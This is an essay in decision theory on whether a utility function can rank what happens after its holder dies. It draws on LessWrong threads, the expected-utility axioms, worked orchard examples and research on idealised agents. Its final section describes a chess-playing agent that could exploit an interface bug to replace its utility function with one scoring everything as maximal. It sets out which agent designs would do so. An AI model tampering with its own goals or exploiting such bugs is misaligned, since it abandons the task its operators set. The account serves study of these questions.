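# Whether a utility function can value what happens after its holder has died

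## What does it mean to have a preference about the time after one's death?

A preference about the time after one's death is a living person's preference about how things go once that person has died. People who write wills, plant slow-growing trees or give money to research that will outlast them appear to have such preferences. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether death, or anything that follows it, can matter to the person who dies. The narrower question in decision theory, the formal study of choice, is whether an agent's rule for ranking outcomes can rank two outcomes that differ only after the agent has died.

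A typical version of the dispute appeared in December 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. In a thread titled "Caring about what happens after you die", a contributor described a conversation they had had more than once. They would say that they wanted to live forever but that, failing this, they would still like some sort of sapient life to carry on. The other person would ask how or why they should care, since they would be dead by then. The contributor had tried replying that it is their present self who cares which future comes about, but this never worked, and they asked the forum for a better way to put it.

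Looking for common ground, one commenter asked whether the sceptic also thought it was stupid to write a will or have children. Another took the sceptic's side, writing as a character called "Bob". Bob does not intend to have children and believes that people who want them are wrong, but he agrees that wills are sensible once someone has committed to having children. He wants to maximise his own utility, and he is wary of the "warm fuzzies" that some actions give him because he knows his brain is full of biases.

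A will takes effect only after its author has died. If a will is a sensible tool for a parent, as Bob concedes, then a parent can have a goal about what happens after death and choose means to it, unless the will's only use is to give the parent peace of mind. Bob could still object to having such a goal, but he would have to accept that having one is possible.

### Utility functions and what they rank

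The two sides of the thread did not always mean the same thing by "utility". In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that the agent prefers the outcome, or the gamble over outcomes, with the higher expected number. A gamble's expected number is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability. Someone who assigns 10 to coffee, 6 to tea and 0 to no drink will choose a certain cup of tea over an even chance of coffee or nothing, because the gamble's expected number is only 5.

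The numbers a utility function assigns represent only preferences. Utility in this sense is not happiness, as a commenter pointed out under an earlier LessWrong post, De Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009). So when Bob says he wants to maximise his own utility, he does not yet disagree with the poster, who could say the same about a different function. They disagree only if Bob uses "utility" to mean something he gets to enjoy.

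Real people do not have consistent utility functions. Several of De Blanc's commenters objected that human beings are not utility maximisers at all, and one thought people's preferences were probably circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function is an idealised, consistent version of what a person wants. A 2011 LessWrong guide, *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, therefore warns readers against inferring theirs from their past behaviour. It recommends imagining different outcomes and asking which seems preferable, or which would be good news. It advises anyone who values more than their own happiness not to ask which outcome they would be happier in. This advice allows for preferences about times when the person will be neither happy nor unhappy.

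The outcomes are histories, which are complete possible courses of events, including what happens after the agent's death. Suppose Ines owns a small wood and dies at eighty-one. Two histories are the same for every day of her life, but in one the wood stands for another century, and in the other a new owner fells it the spring after her death.

The domain of a utility function is the set of things to which it assigns numbers. If a critic's star ratings cover only restaurants, a film has no rating, which is different from having a low one. If Ines's utility function assigns numbers only to moments of her own experience, it cannot distinguish between the two histories, because her experience is the same in both. If its domain is the set of histories, it assigns a number to each, and those numbers can differ.

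In the 2011 guide, the domain of a utility function is entire histories of the world. This allows the two histories to receive different numbers but does not require it, since a person who cares nothing for the wood will give both the same number. The guide ends with a rough outline of its author's own utility function, which includes a large negative value for the extinction of humanity, without requiring that the extinction happen within the author's lifetime.

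A final preference is a preference for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is for something as a means to something else. Commenters in the 2012 thread illustrated the difference with a stock example from the forum, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine wants nickel only because nickel can become paperclips. Bob's player suspected that people who say they care about the time after their death likewise care about it only as a means to some other goal. A critic replied that this gets causation backwards, because something that happens after a death can't be a means to anything before it.

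The reply is sound, because felling the wood after Ines has died cannot cause anything in her life. She might want the wood to stand for the sake of the owls in it, which would make her preference about the wood instrumental, but her final preference, about the owls, would also concern the time after her death. However, the reply does not rule out that the *thought* of the wood standing does something for Ines while she is alive. That claim is about her thoughts and needs a separate argument.

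### When the valuing takes place

A function is an abstract rule, and carrying it out, or instantiating it, is a physical event. The rule "multiply by seven" gives 56 for 8 even when nobody is working it out. A child or a pocket calculator instantiates the rule for a second or two and then stops. Brains and machines instantiate utility functions in the same sense when they rank outcomes. The 2011 guide says not to expect a utility function to correspond to anything physical.

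The sentence "my utility function will not exist after I die" is ambiguous. It may mean that no brain will then be ranking outcomes, which is true if death is final. It may also mean that the function, as a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, will then assign no number to a felled wood. The second claim does not follow from the first without further argument.

A second distinction is between the time of evaluation, when the agent does the valuing, and the time evaluated, when the valued events take place. The two differ in ordinary cases, as when a historian today deplores a sixteenth-century massacre. They also differ in planning. On De Blanc's account of an expected-utility calculation, the agent takes a plan, extrapolates its possible futures, gives each one a number, and averages the numbers, weighted by probability. The agent does all of this before acting, so Ines can now evaluate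 what happens to a wood in the next century.

On this view, the two people in the poster's story were talking about different times. "My present self does the caring" is about when the evaluation is made, while "You'll be dead" is about the time being evaluated. Both remarks are true and compatible, which may be why the poster's answer never persuaded anyone. To get further, the sceptic has to explain why the agent's absence from the time being evaluated should disqualify a judgement the agent makes now.

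### Choice, benefit and duty

Someone who asks "Why should you care?" about the time after your death may have any of several doubts. They may doubt whether preferences about that time can guide what a person chooses now, whether fulfilling those preferences does the dead person any good, or whether the living owe the dead anything, such as keeping a promise made at a deathbed.

People clearly do make choices with the time after their death in mind. In *The Afterlife*, a set of lectures in moral philosophy, Scheffler (2012) describes wills and bequests as ways people try to extend their agency past death. He also asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal span but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Few people, he thinks, would answer "So what?" on the ground that they will not be around to experience it. He offers this as a conjecture about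 himself and whoever shares his attitudes, and he did not survey anyone. Even if he is right about nearly everyone, Bob could reply that a common attitude may still be a mistake.

In a variant that the philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested to Scheffler, a person can either die sooner, with humanity surviving long afterwards, or live to a ripe old age, with humanity perishing at the moment they die. In the choice Scheffler first described, the longer life would be spent alone on earth, so a wish to avoid loneliness could explain why someone would prefer the early death. Kolodny's version rules out that explanation because the person is never alone. Anyone who picks the shorter life gives up years they would have experienced in exchange for events they won't live to experience.

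The choice shows how a preference about the time after death could guide a decision, and how much it could outweigh. It does not quite prove that the preference is final. Scheffler argues that many present pursuits, such as cancer research, would lose their point for people who knew that humanity was about to end, so a person might take the shorter life partly because the longer one would be hollow.

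The question of benefit is separate from the question of choice, even when nobody has died. People often confuse them because "Why should I care?" sounds like "What would I get out of it?", and a dead person seems to get nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone wants a stranger to recover from a disease. If the stranger recovers, the desire is fulfilled, but only the stranger is better off. The desire could still have led its holder to pay for the medicine. Similarly, Ines may pay a lawyer to protect the wood without believing that its survival will do her any good.

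The confusion can be traced to Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and when it has come we no longer exist. In the encyclopedia's restatement, death can harm someone only if there is a subject who suffers the harm, a harm to suffer, and a time at which it happens. These are conditions on being worse off, and whether they are also conditions on having a preference is a separate question. Accepting Epicurus's view of harm, and concluding that there is no posthumous harm, therefore doesn't settle whether to write a will.

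Whether anyone has a duty to follow Ines's wishes is a separate question, but it can affect her choices. If she expects her heirs to ignore her wishes, she will think the wood is less likely to survive, and she may decide that the lawyer is a waste of money. Her expectation changes the probabilities in her calculation but not the utilities she assigns to the two histories. Those would stay the same even if she were certain that nobody owed her anything.

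### Death as a permanent end

Death here means the permanent end of the agent. The word "permanent" is needed because the usual definitions allow some deaths to be reversed. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, a thing dies when it loses the capacity to sustain itself by vital processes such as respiration, and it stays dead for as long as it lacks that capacity. A frozen embryo is therefore not dead, since warming can restart it. But if a future device separated a person into atoms, stored them and later reassembled the person, that person would have died and returned to life. If Ines expected to return in that way, her wishes about the years after her return would be ordinary wishes about her own future.

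Philosophers also disagree about what ends at death. Some hold that a person is a human animal, others that a person is a mind, and others that survival depends on psychological features such as memory. These views can imply different answers about whether a patient still exists, for instance when the cerebrum has died but the brainstem keeps the body going. The philosopher Fred Feldman has even defended the view that people go on existing for a while as corpses. The question of choice does not depend on which view is right. Neither a corpse nor a body without a working mind ranks outcomes, so the relevant point is the one after which nothing is left that could hold the preferences or act on them.

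Belief in an afterlife would change the question. A person who expected to survive death as a conscious being would expect the preferences to have a holder at the time evaluated, and might expect that holder to look on. Scheffler, who believes that biological death is the final and irrevocable end of an individual's life, limits his claims in the first instance to people who share that belief. (The "afterlife" of his title is mostly the continued life of other people, which is compatible with the permanent death of each.)

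If death is permanent, a sceptic who objects that "you'll be dead" can mean either that the utility function will not exist when the events it ranks occur, or that its holder will never observe the result.

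## Does decision theory allow a utility function to cover times after death?

Both objections have to come from outside standard decision theory, because it has no rule confining a utility function to its holder's lifetime. Its central rule is that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility:

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × u(h)

Here *a* is an action, *h* is a possible history, P(h | a) is the probability of *h* if the agent takes *a*, and u(h) is the utility of *h*. The value of the action, V(a), is the sum (Σ) of probability times utility over all possible histories.

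### What the axioms require

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about which preferences fit this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out its four conditions, or axioms. Completeness requires that the agent prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks gambles as the agent does.

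None of these conditions depends on what the outcomes contain or when the events in them take place. An agent who ranks gambles by expected utility meets all four with any utility function over a finite set of histories, including one that depends on the state of a wood a century after its owner's death. The ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of real numbers is. It satisfies continuity because expected utility changes continuously with the probabilities. It satisfies independence because the part that two gambles share adds the same amount to the expected utility of each.

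The same point appears in work on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, apply the axioms to trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and note that the axioms alone allow every ordering of them. In their example, an agent reaches the same state by one of two routes and then has two ways to continue, and its preference between these may depend on the route it took. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general result that preferences over gambles on finitely many trajectories satisfy the axioms exactly when some function from trajectories to numbers represents them.

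The axioms do restrict how an agent trades one outcome against another. A father violates continuity if he would refuse any comfort for himself that carried even the slightest risk of ruining his daughter after his death. He would accept the comfort at zero risk but refuse it at any higher risk, so no level of risk would leave him indifferent. Someone who gave the same absolute priority to their own survival would violate continuity too. According to the encyclopedia, many people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though they think they would never risk their life for ten dollars. Continuity limits how much weight a concern can have, whether it is about the agent's life or what happens after it.

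Some critics consider the theory too permissive, since almost any pattern of choice is consistent under some description of the outcomes. One response the encyclopedia discusses is to add rules about which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. A sceptic could propose a rule against caring about differences that arise after one's death, but this would be a new premise that the sceptic would have to defend on grounds other than the four axioms.

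### Two histories and an orchard

A utility function has a posthumous term if it assigns different numbers to at least one pair of histories that differ only after the agent dies. Otherwise, it is an alive-only function.

Ana is near death and owns an orchard. She can sell it to a buyer who will cut down the trees after she dies, and the money will bring her 10 units of comfort. If she leaves it in trust instead, she will get 8 units of comfort and the trees will be left standing after her death. She values their survival for its own sake at 5 units.

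| Ana's choice | Comfort before death | Trees after death | Full function | Alive-only function |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sell the orchard | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave it in trust | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 |

If Ana's utility function counts what happens after her death, the trust scores 13 and selling scores 10, so she chooses the trust. If it counts only what happens while she is alive, selling scores 10 and the trust scores 8, so she sells. Both functions are consistent, since each ranks her options by a single set of numbers. Expected-utility theory therefore allows a utility function to cover times after death but doesn't require it to, and leaves open whether it is reasonable to count only what happens during one's life.

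The 5 units have a definite meaning in terms of Ana's choices, even though she will never experience them. Suppose the trustees might break their word and fell the trees after her death, and ignore any worry this causes her. The history in which they keep their word is worth 13, and the one in which they break it is worth 8. The two histories are identical until Ana dies, so the difference of 5 must come from a posthumous term in her full function.

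If the trustees keep their word with probability p, the trust is worth 13p + 8(1 − p), or 8 + 5p. This equals the 10 units from selling when p is 0.4. Ana will choose the trust if she thinks the trees' chance is better than 40 per cent, and sell if she thinks it is worse. Someone could find out how much the trees matter to her by asking where that threshold lies. With the alive-only function, the trust would be worth 8 at any value of p, so there would be no threshold.

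### Adding up the years

The orchard example adds comfort and trees together. The general form of such a sum is

u(h) = Σₜ uₜ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and uₜ is the function that assigns a number to that state. A posthumous term is then any part of the sum that varies with the state of the world after the agent's death. (Economists' models of saving often include a term of this kind for bequests.)

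The four axioms do not imply additivity. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, add a fifth axiom to obtain a sum of rewards that each depend only on the latest step. In the axiom's simplest version, the agent has an equal chance of either of two histories and must be indifferent about which one has a given event added to its beginning. The event therefore cannot be worth more before one history than before the other.

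Ana could easily have preferences that violate this condition. Perhaps she wants the orchard to survive only because she promised her brother that it would. Its survival after her death then matters to her only in combination with a promise she made while alive. A utility function over whole histories can assign a number to that combination, but a sum of separate yearly numbers can't, unless the later states include some record of the promise. An objection to adding up separate values for the years after death therefore doesn't apply to a utility function over whole histories.

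Bowling and colleagues also give a way to write any utility function over finite histories as a sum, with one number for each step. Each number is the change in utility that the step brings about, and it can depend on everything that came before. If the trustees break their word in the year after Ana's death, that step has a value of −5. This method may require a complete memory of the past.

### What "zero utility when dead" can mean

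The numbers in a utility function represent only preferences, and the axioms leave the choice of zero and unit open, as with temperature. People sometimes object that their utility will be zero once they are dead, which would be plausible if utility meant happiness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and would be equally happy with Bangkok or a lottery that gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can be 0, ¾ and 1, or 1, 4 and 5. Both sets represent the same preferences, although Amsterdam has a utility of zero in only one.

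The same applies to Ana's histories. Subtracting 13 from each one's utility gives −5 for the broken trust, −3 for the sale and 0 for the trust that lasts, which is the history in which she gets everything she wants after her death. She still prefers the trust whenever its chance of lasting is above 40 per cent.

The claim about zero utility can mean only that u is constant across futures that differ only after death, which makes u an alive-only function. The two-histories test gives the same result on every permissible scale, because changing the zero does not affect the difference between two histories, and changing the unit only multiplies it by a positive number. Some people may have an alive-only function, but the fact that they will die does not show that they do. Ana will die too, and her full function gives 13 to one future and 8 to another that differs only after her death.

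### When the length of life varies

When a utility function adds up values for each year, giving 0 to the years after death affects preferences between options that differ in length of life. If a person's function gives 2 units to each year of life and 0 to each year afterwards, five more years of life are worth 10 and three more are worth 6, so the person prefers five.

Subtracting 3 from each living year makes each worth −1, so five years are worth −5, three years are worth −3, and the person now prefers three. The preference reverses because the subtraction takes 15 units from the longer life and only 9 from the shorter one. A harmless change of zero would take the same amount from both totals, for example by subtracting 3 from all five years, whether or not the person is alive in them. The longer life is then worth −5 and the shorter one −9, which restores the original gap of 4 units.

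A zero for years after death therefore represents a preference between living another year and being dead for that year, not a preference about what happens in the world after death. Someone with an alive-only function can care a great deal about when they die while being indifferent to everything that happens afterwards.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a matching result for idealised artificial agents. After each action in their model, the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent chooses its actions to maximise its expected total of discounted rewards, in which later rewards may count for less. It dies when the environment returns no percept. Since the agent is a rule for choosing an action after each percept, it can then take no further actions.

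The model represents the chance of death by letting the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to less than one. If they add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying at that step. Martin and colleagues also consider a second definition, in which death is a permanent state that always returns the same percept. They prove that a value-maximising agent behaves identically under the two definitions if the reward in the permanent state is 0.

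They then consider an agent that has a correct model of its environment, receives bounded rewards, and always has at least one action whose value is not zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best, because death keeps its implicit value of 0. If the model included an explicit death state whose reward shifted along with the others, the agent's behaviour would not change.

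Those theorems cover cases where death is certain. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example with a risk of death in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At each step, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a risky action that is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or end the interaction with no reward. The first step has a weight of ½, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth ⅔. This result also depends on counting death as 0. If every step from death onward counted as more than ½, the risky policy would be worth more than the safe one.

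The utility functions in these models have no terms for events after the agent's death, because they are defined over histories of the agent's own actions and percepts, which stop when the percepts stop. Wyeth and Hutter allow a history that ends early to have a utility other than the sum of its rewards, but two worlds that differ only after the agent's last percept still share the same history and so must have the same utility. This limitation comes from the modellers' choice to define utility over such histories.

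Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability should represent death. It may instead reflect ignorance, when a hypothesis stops making predictions, and they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. This doubt affects how well the model describes dying, but not the arithmetic about shifting rewards.

Death also complicates the probabilities in the expected-utility formula. Martin and colleagues examine AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its environment by weighing computable hypotheses and favouring simpler ones. It receives evidence only while it is alive, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. Under their assumptions, its estimated chance of death on the path it follows tends towards zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still assign a high chance of death to an action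 it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. Ana has better evidence about her own mortality because she has seen other people die.

### Jeffrey's alternative

It may seem far-fetched that a dying woman ranks complete histories of the world. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, published in 1965, preferences attach to propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. Actions are propositions too, such as "Ana leaves the orchard in trust". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each one is if the proposition is true:

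Des(p) = Σᵢ P(pᵢ | p) × Des(pᵢ)

Twenty years after Ana's death, the orchard may still be standing, or her trustees may have felled it. If these outcomes have desirabilities of 13 and 8, and she thinks the first is 90 per cent likely given that she sets up the trust, then setting it up has a desirability of 12.5. The encyclopedia's example of a proposition is that it rains at time t, and Jeffrey's theory does not require t to fall within the agent's lifetime.

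Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, favours this approach partly because it lets an agent evaluate events without evaluating entire worlds. Ana can want the orchard to be standing in twenty years without having a view about the year 3000. A review appended to Demski's essay replies that Jeffrey's framework only hints at how an agent should describe the world and revise its evaluations. Preferences can concern later times whichever side is right.

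The two-histories test detects a posthumous term in Ana's utility function only if the two propositions specify the same facts about everything in her life that matters to her, and differ only in what happens later. Otherwise, she might prefer "the orchard outlives me by twenty years" to "the orchard dies soon after me" because the first suggests that the trees were healthy while she was still eating their fruit. Her preference would then be about her own lifetime.

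Jeffrey's theory also determines the numbers less precisely. The same preferences can fit several desirability functions that differ in more than their zero point and unit, and can also fit different probability functions. The desirability functions all rank the propositions in the same order. If Ana prefers the trees to survive when everything that matters about her life is settled, every one of these functions will reflect that preference, but they may differ in how much weight they give the trees relative to her comfort.

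### A future with no end

The future after Ana's death may be infinite. If she assigns 1 unit to every year in which an orchard stands, an orchard that stands for ever has an infinite total. A second everlasting orchard that she values at 2 units a year also has an infinite total, so we can't tell from the totals which she prefers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as the encyclopedia states it, doesn't settle such cases because it covers only a finite set of outcomes.

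A utility function that covers only its holder's lifetime avoids the problem if there is a limit on how long the holder can live and how much each year can be worth. An immortal who cared only about their own pleasure would also face the problem, so it arises from the endless future rather than from the holder's death.

One remedy is to discount later years. If each year counts for 95 per cent as much as the year before, 1 unit a year for ever adds up to 20 and 2 units a year add up to 40. The totals are finite as long as there is a limit to how much any single year can be worth before discounting. But a year a century away then counts for only about 0.6 per cent as much as the first. The encyclopedia treats discounting as structure in an agent's preferences beyond what the expected-utility axioms require, so Ana can be consistent without it.

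Another remedy is to bound utility, so that no history can be worth more than, say, 100 units or less than −100. Expected utilities then stay finite even if the future is endless, but there may still be no best choice. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent receives a reward only the first time it takes a particular action, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it takes that action at step t.

Ana would face the same problem if her trust could replant the orchard only once, in a year she had to name in advance, and she valued replanting in year t at 1 − 1/t. Replanting would be worth 0.5 in year 2, 0.9 in year 10 and 0.99 in year 100, and never replanting would be worth 0. Every value is below 1, but whichever year she named, the next would be better.

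Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means, roughly, that events after step n make less and less difference to the utility of a history as n grows. This condition, which is different from the continuity axiom, guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Discounting bounded rewards satisfies it if the discount weights add up to a finite total. If Ana discounted her replanting by 5 per cent a year, the best year to name would be the fifth.

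Demski is reluctant to rule out every discontinuous preference. In his example, pressing a button at any time is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. Ana could similarly want someone to replant the orchard eventually, without caring when. In Jeffrey's framework, she can evaluate this by estimating the probability that it will ever happen, without inspecting an endless history. According to the review of Demski's essay, decision theory probably doesn't need such preferences.

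An agent can also compare endless futures without discounting them. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected running total is never lower. By this rule, 2 units a year are better than 1. But if the yearly values alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0, so it is repeatedly above and then below that of a future whose total stays at one half. Neither future is then at least as good as the other, so an agent who wants to count distant years as fully as near ones may have to give up completeness.

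## How can a function that will no longer exist decide what matters at that time?

The objection from non-existence starts from the fact that a person's utility function ranks outcomes only while a brain is carrying it out. After Ana dies, nothing will rank her orchard above a field of stumps on her behalf. An objector might compare her to a judge who claims to rule on cases that will come up after the court has closed for good. The objector says that whatever matters in 2100 has to matter to someone in 2100, and Ana's function will no longer exist then to make anything matter.

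This objection conflates two claims. The first is that a function nobody is running produces no numbers, so events after death get none. The second is that we should judge each period by the preferences that exist then. If so, Ana's present preferences don't count when we judge 2100, even if they assign it a number. The second claim is harder to answer, because people often defer to the preferences they expect to have later.

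### Getting a number without running the function later

Suppose a delivery firm's software works out on Wednesday which route will cost least on Thursday. If the firm switches the computer off on Wednesday night, the driver can still take the cheapest route in the morning. The software evaluated Thursday's routes on Wednesday, and nothing has to repeat the calculation on Thursday.

Ana's case has the same structure. She uses the numbers she gives to the two histories to decide whether to sign the trust deed. Once she has signed, the function is no longer needed, because the deed, a bank account and some trustees keep the trees standing in later decades, and none of these depends on her brain.

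A brain can also value what happens in places far from it. *Is There Value After Death* (2008), a blog post, compares an atheist's concern for the time after death with concern for parts of the world outside his immediate surroundings. Someone in Leeds can want a bridge in Peru to hold, although no brain in Peru is running their utility function. The function runs in Leeds whether or not the person learns what happens to the bridge, so a sceptic who objects that news could reach them from Peru is describing a difference in what they can observe, not in where or when the function runs.

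A living person's function also stops running from time to time. A father goes to bed after asking his sister to feed the baby at three. At three he is in dreamless sleep and his brain is not ranking a fed baby above a hungry one, but his preference was still about three o'clock. General anaesthesia is a stronger test, since a noise in the room won't wake the patient. She ranks nothing while she is unconscious, but she can have a preference about that period beforehand, and may tell the surgeon not to let students practise on her then, even if it would leave no mark and nobody would ever tell her.

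The objector can reply that sleeping people still have preferences, because their brains store them and use them again on waking. That seems right, but it abandons the claim about output, since a stored function produces no output during sleep. The objector needs a different rule, on which a preference covers a period only if its holder still stores it then or will use it again afterwards.

Suppose two patients give the surgeon the same instruction. One wakes up, and the other dies an hour into the operation without waking. At a quarter past ten, both are unconscious and both brains still store the preference. If a preference applies during unconsciousness only when it runs again afterwards, then only the first patient's preference applied at a quarter past ten, because the other patient had a haemorrhage at eleven. That is odd, because both gave the instruction while awake and for the same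 reason. A rule that requires only storage avoids this result, but its defender has to explain why storage should matter when a stored preference isn't producing anything. The example shows that a function can apply while it isn't running, but leaves open whether a permanent gap is different for some other reason.

One LessWrong commenter, who put their own survival first and their species' survival second, hoped that their utility function might exist again after their death. They argued that if humanity lasts, its members will keep producing new combinations of traits, and eventually someone may have the same utility function or one too similar to tell apart. They admitted that the chance was slim and said they would much rather not die. When someone pointed out that this reasoning made the survival of the species a means to something else, they agreed that they had been wrong to call it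 an intrinsic value.

A later copy of Ana's utility function would not help, because even if someone with exactly her function appears in 2400, nobody will have it in 2100. The commenter's wish also concerns a time when nobody will have their function, since humanity has to survive all the centuries before the copy appears.

Ana's function differs from other functions because her brain is carrying it out now, while she holds the pen. It will lose that role when she dies, but by then she will have made the choice. Its existence as an abstract rule doesn't answer the objection. Her function will still exist in 2100 in the same sense as the number seven, but so will the function that gives 13 to the felled orchard and 8 to the standing one, and so will a function that ranks histories by how many bricks they contain. Existing in that sense gives none of them any authority over the orchard.

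Her function therefore determines which future she now tries to bring about, and it decides nothing in 2100. The concurrence requirement, that a desire and its fulfilment must exist at the same time, applies to the separate question of whether the orchard's survival would make her life go better.

### Judging each period by its own preferences

The claim about authority is plausible in ordinary cases. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes a man called Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park at ninety, should he live that long, in return for an extra £50 this month. He would enjoy the trip enormously now but probably won't at ninety. Paying seems foolish, and the obvious explanation is that his preferences at ninety should count when we judge the trip. An objector can generalise this into a rule that we should judge every period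 by the preferences that exist in it.

The rule is hard to accept when people expect to have preferences that now appal them. A LessWrong contributor, erratio, imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing his other values. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want his future self to do things his present self is uncomfortable with. If he judged the years after the pill by the preferences he would have then, he wouldn't object to the murders he might commit.

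In *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, a LessWrong thread about changing preferences, a commenter asks the reader to imagine that someone will break in tonight and rewire their brain so that they want to commit mass murder. Today, the reader would warn somebody who could stop them rather than buy knives to make things easier for their future self. The commenter concludes that your values are the ones you hold now, though these may include wanting your later desires to come true.

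This also explains why Erik should keep his £50. He now wants his ninety-year-old self to have a good time, so he doesn't need a general rule that the preferences held in each period decide what matters in that period. The commenter takes the same view of future people. If they wanted only to paint eggs, the commenter would be a little disappointed but would still want to help them, though not if they wanted to torture the innocent.

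These examples may owe some of their force to the victims. Murder would be wrong whatever the murderer preferred. As Arbital's online reference entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* puts it, a pill that changes what you think is right should not change what is right. In *Prudence* (1980), the philosopher Phillip Bricker imagines a case with no victims, in which a complacency pill makes whoever takes it completely satisfied with their life, whatever happens. People who would find this sort of contentment abhorrent could take the pill and never regret it. He thinks most people would still say that there is a limit to how far one can prudently tamper with one's own mind.

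Bricker's theory makes this hard to explain, because he judges a life by the preferences of the person who lives it. He supports the theory with the example of a would-be philosopher who can either take a teaching job in Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. The man hates the thought of country living, but if he moved he would soon prefer a rodeo to a symphony, and he would be far more satisfied than he would be driving a taxi. Bricker thinks that moving is the prudent choice. By the same reasoning, taking the complacency pill seems prudent too. Bricker avoids that conclusion by suggesting that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death, so that taking the pill would be a kind of suicide. He also suspects that there are cases between survival and death, which a full theory would have to accommodate.

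The examples don't all favour present preferences. Moving to Wyoming may be a good idea even for someone who dislikes the prospect, though he might also have a present reason to go if he wants to be satisfied later. Gandhi's refusal, however, is difficult to explain unless his present preferences determine what matters at a time when he would no longer hold them.

### What an agent does if it follows the rule

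Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined the rule in a mathematical model. At each step, an idealised agent takes an action and receives a percept, and it can also choose which utility function it will have next. Every function assigns each step a number between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

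- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every future step with its present function. It predicts the future as if its present policy, or rule for choosing actions, would go on making the choices, whatever changes it made to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also scores every future step with its present function, but it predicts that any new policy it adopts will make the later choices.

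The totals whose expected values the agents try to maximise are:

Hedonistic: Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ)

Ignorant and realistic: Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ)

Here *t* is the present step, *k* runs over the present and later steps, hₖ is the history up to step *k*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In the hedonistic total, the subscript on *u* changes with *k*, so each step is scored by the utility function the agent has at that step. This is the rule that each period should be judged by the preferences held in it. In the other total, the subscript stays at *t*, so the agent's present utility function scores every step. The ignorant and realistic agents differ only in the probabilities they give to the histories.

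Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and scores points for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Suppose ten equally weighted games remain, and a win scores 1 and a loss 0. The agent will win seven games if it keeps its present function, but only one if it switches to the constant function, because it will then have no reason to prefer good moves.

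| Agent | Total if it keeps its function | Total if it installs the constant function | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 | Installs the constant function |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 7 | 1 | Keeps its function |

The hedonistic agent gives the change a score of 10 because its new function will give every game full marks. The ignorant agent expects to win seven games either way because it overlooks how the change will affect its play. The realistic agent foresees one win and scores that win with its current function.

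Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, always installing the constant function is an optimal policy, because it achieves the highest total the model allows, 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent calculates the same total whether or not it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its first utility function, at least in the course of events that actually unfolds. It may still change itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not modify its utility function if it makes only changes that strictly increase the value it expects, a restriction Everitt and colleagues do not need.

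The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and knows what each modification would do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result does not hold for agents of limited rationality. A person who tries to stay faithful to their present goals may therefore fail because of bad judgement.

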